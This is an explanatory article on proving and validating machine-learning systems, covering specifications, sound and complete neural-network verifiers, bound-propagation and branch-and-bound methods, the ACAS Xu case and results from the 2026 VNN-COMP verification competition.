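# Mathematical proof and its substitutes in validating machine-learning systems

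## What it means to prove, verify and validate a learned system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that a computer system does what a precise description requires. Chip makers use it on hardware designs, and programmers have used it on compilers and operating-system kernels. In machine learning, developers build software by supplying examples of a task, and an algorithm adjusts a general-purpose mathematical function until its outputs fit them. Formal verification is awkward to apply to such software because developers have supplied examples instead of the precise description that a proof would need.

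A learned component of a system is one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than hand-written rules. Most systems combine learned components with ordinary software. In a car, for example, the pedestrian detector may be learned while the code that applies the brakes is written by hand.

### How training fixes what a network does

The learned component that researchers most often try to verify is a neural network. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, treats it as a graph of simple operations: numbers enter at one end, each node computes something from the numbers it receives, and numbers come out at the other end. His smallest example multiplies its input by 2, adds 1, and replaces a negative result with zero, so that it computes

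f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1).

The operation max(0, ·), called ReLU, returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, and appears in many networks. The 2 and the 1 are the network's parameters, loosely called its weights. An image classifier has many more of the same components. It takes pixel intensities as inputs, gives each possible label a score, and returns the label with the highest score.

Training finds the weights. Suppose a developer does not know the rule "2x + 1" and has only three examples of it, in which 0 should give 1, 1 should give 3, and 2 should give 5. She starts with arbitrary weights, say 1 and 0, and chooses a loss function, which measures how far an output is from the correct one. Here she uses the squared difference. For the input 1, the network returns 1 instead of 3, so the loss is 4. She uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to reduce the loss. A small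 step changes the weights to 1.4 and 0.4, the output to 1.8 and the loss to 1.44. The training program repeats this over all the examples, and the weights gradually approach 2 and 1.

People wrote that loop and chose the network's shape and loss function, but the program derived the weights 2 and 1 from the examples. Different examples would have produced different weights and so different behaviour. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by a group drawn largely from the aviation, rail and car industries, says that data essentially determine what a learned component does, whereas instructions determine what a classical algorithm does, and calls this a basic difference. An inspector can still read the rule off the toy network's weights. She cannot do so with millions of weights, and there is no program text to read in their place.

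### What a proof establishes about an ordinary program

In June 1949 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk on how to check a program. His example, which Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, reproduces, computes the factorial n! = 1 × 2 × … × n using only additions. Filliâtre, in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, has rewritten it for Why3, a software tool for proving programs correct. In plain notation, one of his versions looks like this:

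```
start with a whole number n ≥ 0
u := 1
for r = 0, 1, ..., n−1:      here u = r!
    v := u
    for s = 1, ..., r:       here u = s × r!
        u := u + v
return u                     the result is n!
```

The program is on the left, and the remarks on the right are claims about it. The proof derives each claim from the ones before. When the outer loop starts, r is 0 and u is 1, which is 0!. Suppose u equals r! at the start of some round. The inner loop adds r! to u r times, so u ends the round at r! + r × r! = (r + 1) × r! = (r + 1)!. The claim is therefore true again for the next round. After the last round, u is n!. Both loops run a fixed number of times, so the program stops. Turing's version looped until a condition became true, so he needed a separate argument that it stops. He gave a quantity that shrinks at every step and reaches zero at the end.

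The proof shows that the program is correct for every n without running it, whereas running it with n = 4 and seeing 24 would confirm only that case.

Turing's proof applies to the running program, however, only if every result fits in the machine. His routine could only deliver results below 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion, and he remarked in passing that he had ignored this limit. The largest factorial that fits is 14!, about 87 billion. For 15!, about 1.3 trillion, the proved program would wrongly return 208,162,740,224 on a machine that drops the overflow. The proof contains no mistake, but it is about the infinitely many whole numbers, and the machine can represent only finitely many of them. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) stated the general rule that a proof carries over to a running program only if the implementation of the programming language obeys the axioms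 the proof used. Full certainty would also require proofs about the compiler and the hardware, and even then it would depend on the electronics working reliably.

### Specification, verification and validation

Hoare wrote such claims as P {Q} R, meaning that if the precondition P is true before program Q runs, the postcondition R is true when it finishes. Together, a precondition and a postcondition make a specification. This is a precise statement of what a system must do, and someone can check the system against it. For the factorial program, P is that n is a non-negative whole number, and R is that the result equals n!, so the specification fully determines the output.

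Verification means checking, by any method, that a system meets its specification. Formal verification does this with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated set. Validation means checking that the system, its specification or the approach suits the real purpose. Here "approach" means the method people use to build a learned component, test it or argue that it is safe. IEEE (2024), the engineers' professional body, likewise distinguishes conforming to requirements from satisfying the intended use and the users' needs in its current standard. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards institute, adopts an international definition under which validation requires "objective evidence" about a specific intended use.

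Suppose a caterer wants to know how many ways n guests can sit around a circular table, counting rotations as the same arrangement. The answer is (n − 1)!. If she buys a program proved to compute n!, it passes verification but fails validation. The proof is correct, but the specification is wrong for her purpose. Further proofs about the program would not reveal this, so someone has to compare the specification with what she needs.

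Albarghouthi calls a Turing-style proof of full correctness unrealistic for learned components that perform tasks such as recognising cats, because nobody can define those tasks mathematically. People can often write a partial specification instead, which precisely states one property the system must have and leaves the rest of its behaviour open. In one of his examples, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the network must give the same label to every image whose pixels are all within 0.1 of those in a particular image. This is an example of local robustness, which means that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a set distance of a given one. The property is exact and covers a continuous range of images, but it does not require the label to be right. A network that labels a photograph of a person and all nearby images "cupboard" is locally robust at that photograph.

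### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program for determining whether such properties hold. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) allow it to return "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every property it is given. Szász and colleagues define completeness slightly more narrowly, as returning "true" for every true property. For a sound verifier that always finishes, the two definitions are equivalent, because if it returns "true" for every true property, any other output means that the property is false.

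It is easy to make a verifier sound or complete if it doesn't have to be both. A verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "true" is complete in the narrower sense. Real tools make less drastic compromises. Suppose a network computes max(0, x) in two separate nodes and subtracts one from the other, so that its output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of values at each node will find that, for x between 0 and 1, both nodes range from 0 to 1, and will compute that their difference lies between −1 and 1. That range contains the true output, so the method is sound. But if the verifier is asked to prove that the output never exceeds 0.5, it has to return "unknown", even though the property is true. *FAME* (2026) describes this "don't know" state as the usual result of bounding a network's values loosely.

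The terms "soundness" and "completeness" are not used uniformly, even in standards documents. A draft specification on verifying and validating AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025) first describes soundness as correctly identifying all valid behaviours, which sounds more like completeness, and two sentences later gives the usual definition.

Of the two qualities, people in the field prioritize soundness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scoring for the field's annual contest, which gives 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong result. The weighting seems sensible, because a false "proved" stops an engineer from looking for the other evidence that an "unknown" would prompt them to seek.

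### Four things someone may want to prove

Whether anyone can prove a learned system correct depends on whether "system" means the training code, the learning method, one trained network or the whole deployed system.

The training code is an ordinary program written by people, and parts of it have a full specification, such as the routine that computes the direction of each training step. Turing's kind of proof applies, as does his kind of caveat about machine arithmetic, and the ISO/IEC draft lists checks on this routine among the objectives of formal methods. But correct code guarantees little about the network's behaviour. If the training images of dogs all have the label "cat", flawless code will produce a network that labels dogs as cats. Delseny and colleagues point out that, even with correct code, the search may also stop at weights that are better than their neighbours but not the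 best available.

A learning method generalises if it performs well on inputs outside the training set. Because any training set is a sample and may be unrepresentative, a theorem about generalisation is normally probabilistic. It guarantees that, for most draws of the training data, the error on new data of the same kind will stay within some margin of the error on the training data. This guarantee depends on the new data being of the same kind, which may not remain true. The ISO/IEC draft gives the example of self-driving cars, which are tested on roads full of human drivers but whose surroundings change as more self-driving cars join the traffic.

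A single trained network is much more definite, because its weights no longer change after training. It is a fixed function f, and one can ask whether f(x) meets some condition for every x in a given set. This is logically the same sort of question as the one about the factorial program, and researchers have proved some properties of some networks. Albarghouthi describes such a condition for a network that steers an aircraft away from others. If another aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and flying slowly while the network's own aircraft is flying fast, the network's score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500 (the network chooses the action with the lowest score). Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem, in contrast to the successful verification of conventional systems. Scale is part of the reason. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*,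 by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, puts the networks in the contest's earlier benchmarks at a few hundred to a few million parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for large language models.

A deployed system also contains sensors, other software, a computer and usually people. The proof about the aircraft network covers only the numbers that reach the network. If a faulty sensor supplies 60,000 feet when the intruder is 6,000 feet away, the property still holds but the aircraft is in danger. The computer's result can also differ from that of f because of rounding. Szász and colleagues give the sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes out as 0 in a common number format and rounding mode, while the same terms in the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 give 1. Dolcetti and colleagues conclude that a system is safe only if all its components and all their interactions are, which is too strict if taken literally,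 since engineers often put an unreliable part behind a monitor that catches its failures. But proving the whole system safe would require a mathematical model of the sensors, the weather and the pilot, and the proof would be reliable only to the extent that the model was accurate.

### What different kinds of evidence rule out

Most evidence about learned systems is not proof. A sound verifier might prove the earlier claim that a classifier gives the same label to every image within 0.1 of a photograph c. That proof rules out every exception for the function f that the verifier analysed.

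A test result rules out much less. A developer who tries 1,000 altered copies of the photograph and sees no change of label has excluded exceptions at only those 1,000 points of a continuous range. Hoare described the programmer who tries a reasonably wide variety of cases and then believes that the program will always work, which the tests don't establish. But a single altered image with a different label refutes the claim, and anyone can check it by running the network. So when two tools disagree, the contest's organisers require the tool that reports a violation to produce a counterexample that works.

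If the developer drew her 1,000 images independently and at random and found no exceptions, she can say with 95% confidence that exceptions make up less than 0.3% of the set she drew from. If they made up 0.3% or more, the chance of drawing 1,000 images without one would be below 5%. This bound applies only to images drawn the way she drew them. Exceptions may still exist, and an attacker may search for them rather than draw at random.

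An expert's judgement that the classifier is robust does not by itself rule out any exceptions. But all the other evidence also depends on judgement. Somebody picked 0.1 as the distance, tested changes of brightness but not rotations, and decided that 0.3% was tolerable. NIST's guidance leaves the choices of what to measure and where to set the threshold to human judgement.

Two questions remain. Which properties can be proved, for networks of what size, and on what assumptions about the machine and its surroundings? And where proof is not possible, what makes a substitute worth relying on? The substitute may be a statistical bound, an explanation of how the network works, a safety argument that outsiders have reviewed, or a judgement of how reasonable, correct, meaningful and clear the approach is.

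## Why learned components rarely have a complete specification

The simplest argument against proving learned components correct has nothing to do with their size or with the computing time a proof would take:

1. A proof of full correctness needs a complete specification, which settles for every input what outputs are acceptable.
2. Developers mostly use learning for tasks where nobody can write a complete specification.
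3. So for most learned components, nobody can prove full correctness.

The first premise is true almost by definition, since a proof has to be a proof of something. The second, that learned components rarely have a complete specification, is a claim about what people can write down and what they use learning for, and it could be wrong about either. Albarghouthi holds a strong version of the second premise. He thinks developers use deep learning for translation and image recognition precisely because these tasks lack a definition.

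### Trying to specify a pedestrian detector

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) ask what the specification could be for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects. Suppose this component receives an image as a grid of pixel values and outputs yes or no. The precondition, that every pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255, is easy to write, but the postcondition is hard to write.

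An engineer might first specify a pedestrian detector as "the answer is yes exactly when the image shows a pedestrian". People can understand that, but a verifier works on formulas about pixel values, and "shows a pedestrian" is not such a formula.

She could replace the phrase with a description of a shape, such as an upright figure with a head, shoulders and two legs. She would then have to define "head" and "leg" in terms of pixels, which is the same problem on a smaller scale. Even if she managed it, the rule would leave out a person in a wheelchair, a crouching child, and someone whose head alone is visible behind a parked car, and it would wrongly include a shop mannequin and a film poster. She can add exceptions, but she finds each one by noticing that the rule's result differs from her judgement, which is what she was trying to write down.

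So she might define the answer by human judgement, as yes exactly when at least three of five trained annotators would say yes. This is much more definite, and it resembles how developers label data. But evaluating it on an image requires asking five people, while a proof has to cover every image. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible greyscale images of just 100 by 100 pixels. This definition also sets the wrong standard at night, when all five annotators may miss a person in dark clothes whom the car should avoid.

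Finally, she could define the answer by the facts instead of anyone's opinion, so that it is "yes" exactly when a person is within 50 metres in front of the camera. But a real person and a life-sized photograph on the back of a van can produce the same grid of pixels. A detector that receives only the pixels must give the same answer for both, so it cannot meet a specification that requires "yes" for the person and "no" for the photograph. Requiring the right answer in 99.9% of scenes would avoid the contradiction, but then she would need to specify precisely how often each kind of scene occurs.

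Seshia and colleagues think that specifying such a component may be impossible, and they propose specifying the whole car instead. For example, the car must keep a minimum distance from any object while it moves. An engineer can write that requirement in metres and seconds, and the car doesn't have to distinguish people from other objects to meet it. But to prove that the car keeps its distance, she has to assume that it detects objects, perhaps that its perception component reports everything taller than 30 centimetres within 50 metres. That assumption is a specification of the learned component and again relates pixels to facts about the street, so part of the difficulty remains. Seshia and colleagues also suggest that a "likely specification", which a program infers from observed behaviour, may be enough for testing the component. It would be a poor basis for a proof, because it can include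 the component's mistakes.

### Training data as the specification

People can often collect examples of a behavior even when they cannot write a rule for it. According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the training data specify a learned component. This is a reasonable account of engineering practice, because the data serve the purpose that a requirements document serves elsewhere. The report concludes that developers should set requirements for data collection and quality, whereas most work in machine learning assumes the data already exist.

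Labelled examples are an incomplete specification because they do not determine what should happen for other inputs. A program that stores the training images with their labels and answers "no" to every other image would meet the specification perfectly. Anyone could verify this by running it on the training set, but the program would be useless in a car. Similarly, the three examples in the previous section (0 gives 1, 1 gives 3, 2 gives 5) fit both 2x + 1 and 2x + 1 + x(x − 1)(x − 2). For the input 3, the first rule gives 7 and the second gives 13.

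Data also don't show which feature of an example determined its label. If every pedestrian in the training images is on a zebra crossing, "there is a person" and "there are white stripes" fit the labels equally well. The National Academies treat reliance on such accidental correlations as a pervasive risk. Developers can break up a correlation by collecting different data, but only if they have thought of it. A yes-or-no label also doesn't record how much an error matters. The National Academies want benchmark data sets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each, so that developers can train systems to reduce risk, not just the number of errors.

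More basically, if the training data were literally the specification, then when annotators label a cyclist as a lamp post, a network that answers "lamp post" would be correct. People would call that a labelling mistake, so they must be judging the label by some standard other than the data. It seems better to regard training data as evidence about a specification that people have in mind but have not written down.

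### Learned components that do have a reference

Developers use learning for tasks they can't define, but they also train networks to do something they already know how to do exactly, only faster or with less memory. *No Trust without regulation!* (Terrier, 2023) separates learning-based applications that have a formal specification from those that don't, and gives ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, as a typical example of the first kind.

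The neural network competition contains several others, which Ladner and colleagues describe. In one, a network uses a record's key to predict where a database stores the record. The database holds the true position of every key, so the specification is a list that pairs each range of keys with the range in which the prediction must fall. Such a list can be complete, apart from the error it tolerates. In another, a network predicts how to run an electricity grid. Engineers can check a prediction without knowing the best solution, because power has to balance at every node and the lines, generators and voltages have to stay within limits. The benchmark tests whether the worst violation stays within a tolerance but not whether the solution is cheap, so the specification is partial.

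Proving that a network matches a reference shows that the network is correct only if the reference is correct. In a third benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and the specification requires its output to stay within a margin of linear formulas that were fitted to the network itself. A proof would show that the formulas approximate the network closely, but not that the network steers well.

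Terrier adds that when developers train a component in a simulator, the simulator itself can serve as the formal specification. For the pedestrian detector this would work as follows. A simulator g takes a scene description s, which lists every object and its position, and computes an image g(s). The description already records whether the scene contains a pedestrian, so the requirement on the detector f is

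for every s in S: f(g(s)) = yes exactly when s contains a pedestrian,

where S is a stated set of scenes. Every term in this is a program or a formula, and the engineer can leave vans with life-sized photographs out of S. In exchange, "pedestrian" now means one of the figures that the simulator's makers built. If they built no wheelchair users, the proof covers none, and it carries over to the street only as far as the simulated images resemble camera images.

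Some researchers replace the simulator with a trained image generator. In one competition benchmark, a generator produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the task is to prove that a classifier still labels them correctly. The National Academies consider this a promising way to cover changes such as weather, which simple alterations of pixels cannot describe. But the specification then includes a learned component that has no specification of its own.

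People can write specifications for a fair number of learned components, mainly in control and computer systems. The claim that nobody can write one remains plausible for recognising things in photographs and understanding language, the tasks Albarghouthi had in mind.

### Partial specifications and a language for them

For tasks with no reference, people can still state individual properties, such as local robustness and monotonicity, which requires f(x) to be at least as large as f(x′) whenever x is at least as large as x′. The network that Collins Aerospace contributed to the competition estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part from sensor readings. Its specifications include robustness, monotonicity, and "if-then" rules that require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges. One common notion of fairness requires that two loan applicants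 who differ only in sex get the same score. Albarghouthi also mentions consistency. For example, a network that describes a picture should not put A on top of B, B on top of C, and C on top of A.

A model can satisfy many of these properties and still be incorrect. A detector that always answers "no pedestrian" is locally robust at every image, and a loan model that gives everyone the same score is both monotone and fair. Rules that tie particular inputs to particular outputs, like the if-then rules for the aircraft part, can exclude such networks. But writing enough of those rules for a pedestrian detector would again require defining a pedestrian.

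Monotonicity and fairness are properties that compare two runs of the same network, and VNN-LIB, the standard language for stating properties, had no direct way to express such comparisons until this year. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists the faults of the first version. It had no formal grammar, so verifiers accepted incompatible variants. It allowed only one network with one input and one output, so people merged several networks into one file for verification, which was not the file they deployed. It also had no way to specify number types and did not define what a query means mathematically.

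The new version repairs all of this. Leaving out the line that gives the version number, someone could state the fairness property for a loan model like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,3])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
(declare-network f-copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [1,3])
  (declare-output W real [1,1]))
(assert (== X[0,0] V[0,0]))    ; same income
(assert (== X[0,1] V[0,1]))    ; same postcode
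(assert (== X[0,2] 0.0))       ; one applicant is a man
(assert (== V[0,2] 1.0))       ; the other is a woman
(assert (!= Y[0,0] W[0,0]))    ; their scores differ
```

The query describes a violation of the property. A verifier searches for two applicants who make every line true, and if it proves that none exist, the property holds. Roy and colleagues define the meaning of a query as the question of whether such inputs exist, and they wrote out the whole standard in Agda, a program that checks proofs, to confirm that it is consistent. The word "real" explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in the new language.

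Writing a query in an exact language makes clear which property the verifier checks, but that property may not be the one the query's author intended. The query above would pass a network that ignored sex but gave lower scores to people from a postcode where most residents are women.

### What a proof about a box of embeddings establishes

Researchers have used a benchmark called safeNLP to try to verify properties that depend on the meaning of sentences. It has two data sets, one of questions to a chatbot about whether it is human, and one of medical queries. EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when asked, so a classifier that screens messages has to recognise the question in all its forms. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar et al., 2024) gives "Are you a Robot?" and "Am i texting to a real human?" as two examples from a nearly unlimited number of phrasings.

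Nobody can write a formula for "asks whether the chatbot is human", so the safeNLP benchmark uses a substitute. A program takes a sentence from the data set and generates variants by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. A second language model converts each variant into a list of numbers called an embedding, which should place sentences with similar meanings close together. Each embedding is a point with 30 coordinates, and the program draws the smallest box around the points by taking the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. The verifier must prove that a small network of 128 ReLU units gives the right label to every point in the box. The benchmark contains 1,080 of these tasks and allows 20 seconds for each.

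A successful proof covers infinitely many points, nearly all of which correspond to no sentence. For language, it shows only that the classifier will label a sentence correctly if the sentence's embedding lies in the box. To measure how many paraphrases do lie in the boxes, Casadio and colleagues generated 144,500 variants of the robot questions and 11,209 of the medical queries, and counted how many fell inside boxes of several kinds. The table gives the results for networks that had no special training and were checked with a verifier called ERAN.

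| Data set | Boxes | Boxes proved | New variants inside a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | Tiny cube around each sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | Cube ten times as wide | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions | Box around word-level variants | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical queries | Tiny cube around each sentence | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical queries | Cube ten times as wide | 5.00% | 28.49% |
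| Medical queries | Box around rephrasings | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The tiny cubes give an excellent verification score but almost no information about language, since for the medical queries they contain only 10 of the 11,209 variants. Boxes built from variants contain more, but over half of the new variants still fall outside them, and the last column counts every box, including those the verifier could not prove. A stronger verifier raised the proved share for the word-level boxes from 1.80% to 11.69%. Casadio and colleagues also found that training a network on such boxes makes them easier to prove, and the safeNLP networks were trained this way.

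The box can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which does not ask whether the listener is human. If a rephrasing like that is used to build a box, the specification requires the classifier to misclassify it. People cannot find such errors by reading through a box, because no procedure turns an arbitrary point back into a sentence. They can only embed a candidate sentence and check whether it falls inside the box.

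Researchers don't agree on which changes preserve meaning. Casadio and colleagues include negation among the changes they use to generate sentences of similar meaning. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), which certifies that embeddings stay stable under a declared list of edits, puts negation among the edits that change meaning. Both choices are defensible, because "Aren't you a robot?" means the same as "Are you a robot?", but "this drug is not safe with alcohol" means the opposite of the sentence without "not". The right list depends on what the classifier is for, and someone has to choose it before any proof begins. *Proof-Carrying Certificates* states that this kind of stability "is not a semantic property of the encoder", the program that computes the embeddings. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers models that match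 images with text, lists as an assumption that the angle between two embeddings measures how strongly an image shows an attribute.

### When writing the proof is the easier part

Even people with a good specification often used to go without a proof, because proofs took experts too much time. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) dates the change to the leading models of late 2025, and *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) lists some of the results, including a verified library of 91,000 lines on gaps between prime numbers. Nobody has to trust the model that writes such a proof. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails, so the model's failed attempts do no harm.

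A proof assistant cannot check whether a formal statement is the one that people meant. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a model could prove in seconds that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes the general problem that a specification can be good enough to verify one program yet loose enough to admit incorrect ones.

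Writing a correct formal statement can be slow even for experts. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a team of mathematicians who needed a month to translate the statement of one theorem into Lean, before proving anything. Models also struggle to write specifications. *SWE-Proof* (2026) attaches formal specifications to hundreds of real software-repair tasks. Coding agents solved many more of the tasks when given a correct specification, but gained nothing from writing their own, because their specifications missed part of the behaviour that the task required.

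The same difficulty appears when people write rules for AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions such as searching a database or sending a payment. For example, a translator might render the rule "an agent must log in before it reads data" as "every run that reads data also contains a login". That is a well-formed formula, and a verifier can check plans against it, but a run that reads the data first and logs in afterwards also satisfies it. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found that language models usually get a formula's syntax right but get its meaning right much less often. On one benchmark for translation into a standard language for planning problems, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations had the right meaning. These figures may change, since they come from a single benchmark and the review gives seven of its nine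 main findings the lowest grade of certainty. But the kind of error matters more than its exact rate, because a proof against a mistranslated rule looks just like a proof against the right one.

People can test a specification much as they test a program, by trying it on cases where they already know the verdict. One run with the login in the wrong place would expose the faulty rule. *SWE-Proof* requires each specification to accept the repaired program and reject the version with the bug. Such tests can find mistakes but can't show that none remain, and they assume that somebody can write a specification. *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls the lack of specifications a key bottleneck for ordinary code, where they are often missing only because nobody has made the effort to write them, and AI systems can help with that work. The pedestrian detector lacks a specification for a different reason,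 which a faster prover does not remove.

*AutoAssumption* (Sadalski, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers some algorithms with a complete specification and some without one. The project used a language model to write 89 published algorithms for running language models more efficiently as proofs in Lean. Some of them speed up a large model by having a small one draft its text. The large model serves as the reference, so the specification is that the output must have exactly the same probabilities as the large model's own. The project proved this for eight algorithms, five of which had been published with that claim but no proof. Other algorithms save memory by discarding part of what a model has stored about the text it is reading. Sadalski and colleagues could prove that such an algorithm uses less memory, but not that the model's answers stay good, so they relied on benchmarks for that. They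 say that even when a proof succeeds, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the field means by the problem.

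## Proving a property of one trained network

Once someone has written a partial specification, a verifier can try to prove it for one trained network f. The specification gives a set X of inputs and a condition ψ on the output, and the claim to prove is

for all x in X: ψ(f(x)) is true.

For local robustness at a photograph that the network labels "dog", X is the set of images within the chosen distance of the photograph, and ψ is the condition that the score for "dog" exceeds every other score. Proving this means showing, for each rival label, that its score minus the score for "dog" stays below zero everywhere in X. Much of verification therefore consists of finding an upper bound on an output over a set of inputs.

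Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that verifiers look for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false. They count the property as proved when no counterexample can exist.

Many tools begin with an attack because it takes little compute. The tool uses the same calculus as training, but adjusts the input instead of the weights. It calculates which small change to the image would raise the rival's score fastest, makes that change, and repeats without leaving X. A failed attack doesn't prove that X contains no counterexample, so the tool then has to reason about all of X at once.

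### Interval bounds, linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

A network with two inputs and two ReLU nodes is enough to show how this works:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1.

Suppose f must never exceed 2.5. Let a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂.

Interval bound propagation, the method that takes the least computation, tracks only the range of values at each node. Here a and b each lie between −2 and 2, so ReLU(a) and ReLU(b) each lie between 0 and 2, and f lies between 0 and 4. This bound is sound but loose. f can't reach 4 because a and b would both have to be 2, and a = 2 needs x₂ = 1 while b = 2 needs x₂ = −1. With a bound of 4, the verifier can only return "unknown" for the question about 2.5.

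Linear relaxation, the basis of a family of methods called CROWN, gives a tighter bound because it retains the way a and b depend on the inputs. ReLU has a bend at zero, so no single straight line equals it, but a straight line can lie above it. If a ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, then

ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, this becomes ReLU(a) ≤ a/2 + 1, and the same holds for b. Adding the two gives f ≤ (a + b)/2 + 2. Since a + b = 2x₁, the bound is x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The input x₂ cancels out, which cannot happen with interval bounds. In a deep network, the program starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with such a line until it has a linear formula in the inputs. It can then find the formula's maximum by setting each input to one end of its range.

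Lower bounds work in a similar way, but the slope must be chosen, because any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below ReLU. In the example, slope 0 gives f ≥ 0, which is exact, while slope 1/2 gives f ≥ x₁ and so only f ≥ −1. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient steps, much as training searches for good weights.

The bound of 3 is still too high to settle the question. Branch-and-bound divides the problem into cases in which some ReLUs become exactly linear, and computes a new bound for each case:

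- If a ≤ 0, then ReLU(a) = 0 and f ≤ b/2 + 1, which is at most 2. This case needs no further work.
- If a ≥ 0, then ReLU(a) = a and f ≤ a + b/2 + 1, which can still reach 3. The program splits this case on the sign of b.
  - If b ≥ 0, then f = a + b = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
  - If b ≤ 0, then f = a = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.

In every case, f is at most 2, so the requirement holds. The inputs x₁ = x₂ = 1 give f = 2, so 2 is the maximum.

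For ReLU networks, branch-and-bound is complete, apart from rounding. Once the program has fixed the sign at every ReLU node, the network is linear and the bound is exact. But n nodes have up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 nodes. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

Verifiers still succeed when most of the cases never arise. A good bound can settle a case early, as it did for a ≤ 0. Many nodes also keep the same sign throughout X. If x₁ ranges only from 0.6 to 1 and x₂ from −0.4 to 0.4, then a and b are always positive, f equals 2x₁, and the verifier has nothing to split. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed for exact analysis grows exponentially with the number of nodes that can switch. A smaller X usually has fewer such nodes.

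Some tools track shapes through the network instead of formulas. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), a paper on proving fairness properties, uses zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding a list of directions, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. The verifier encloses X in a zonotope, computes an enclosing zonotope after each layer, and checks whether the last one overlaps the forbidden outputs. In the example, the possible pairs (a, b) form a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). A zonotope represents the diamond exactly, whereas intervals replace it with a square that includes the impossible point (2, 2). Tumlin and colleagues use star sets, which also allow linear constraints on the multipliers, so a condition such as a ≥ 0 can cut the shape.

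### ACAS Xu

The standard test case is the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU nodes in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers describing an encounter with another aircraft and computes a score for each of five turn advisories.

In 2017 a group led by Guy Katz published ten properties for these networks, along with a verifier called Reluplex. One is Albarghouthi's example about a distant, slow intruder. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 cases to verify. Ladner and colleagues report that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished.

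The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per question, and three tools answered all 186, proving 139 of the properties and refuting 47. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds. Some of this progress must come from faster computers, but some also comes from better algorithms. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then computes CROWN bounds without splitting into cases, answered only 92 questions on a machine of the same cost.

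The 139 results are full proofs, apart from rounding. Each of the 47 refutations includes a specific encounter in which the network breaks the rule, which an engineer can study. The ten properties are only a partial specification, however. When the organisers added 50 monotonicity questions about ACAS Xu networks in 2026, four tools refuted all 50. A collision-avoidance score may not need to be monotonic, but a network can satisfy the original properties and fail others that people might ask for.

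### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural-network verifiers that began in 2020, gives the widest view of what these tools can do. Tool builders and outside researchers propose benchmarks, each a group of related networks and properties. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. Each instance, meaning one property of one network, has a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 instances.

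α,β-CROWN, whose current team is at the University of Illinois, won. It combines CROWN bounds with branch-and-bound and evaluates thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 instances (94%), proving 1,982 and refuting 1,182.

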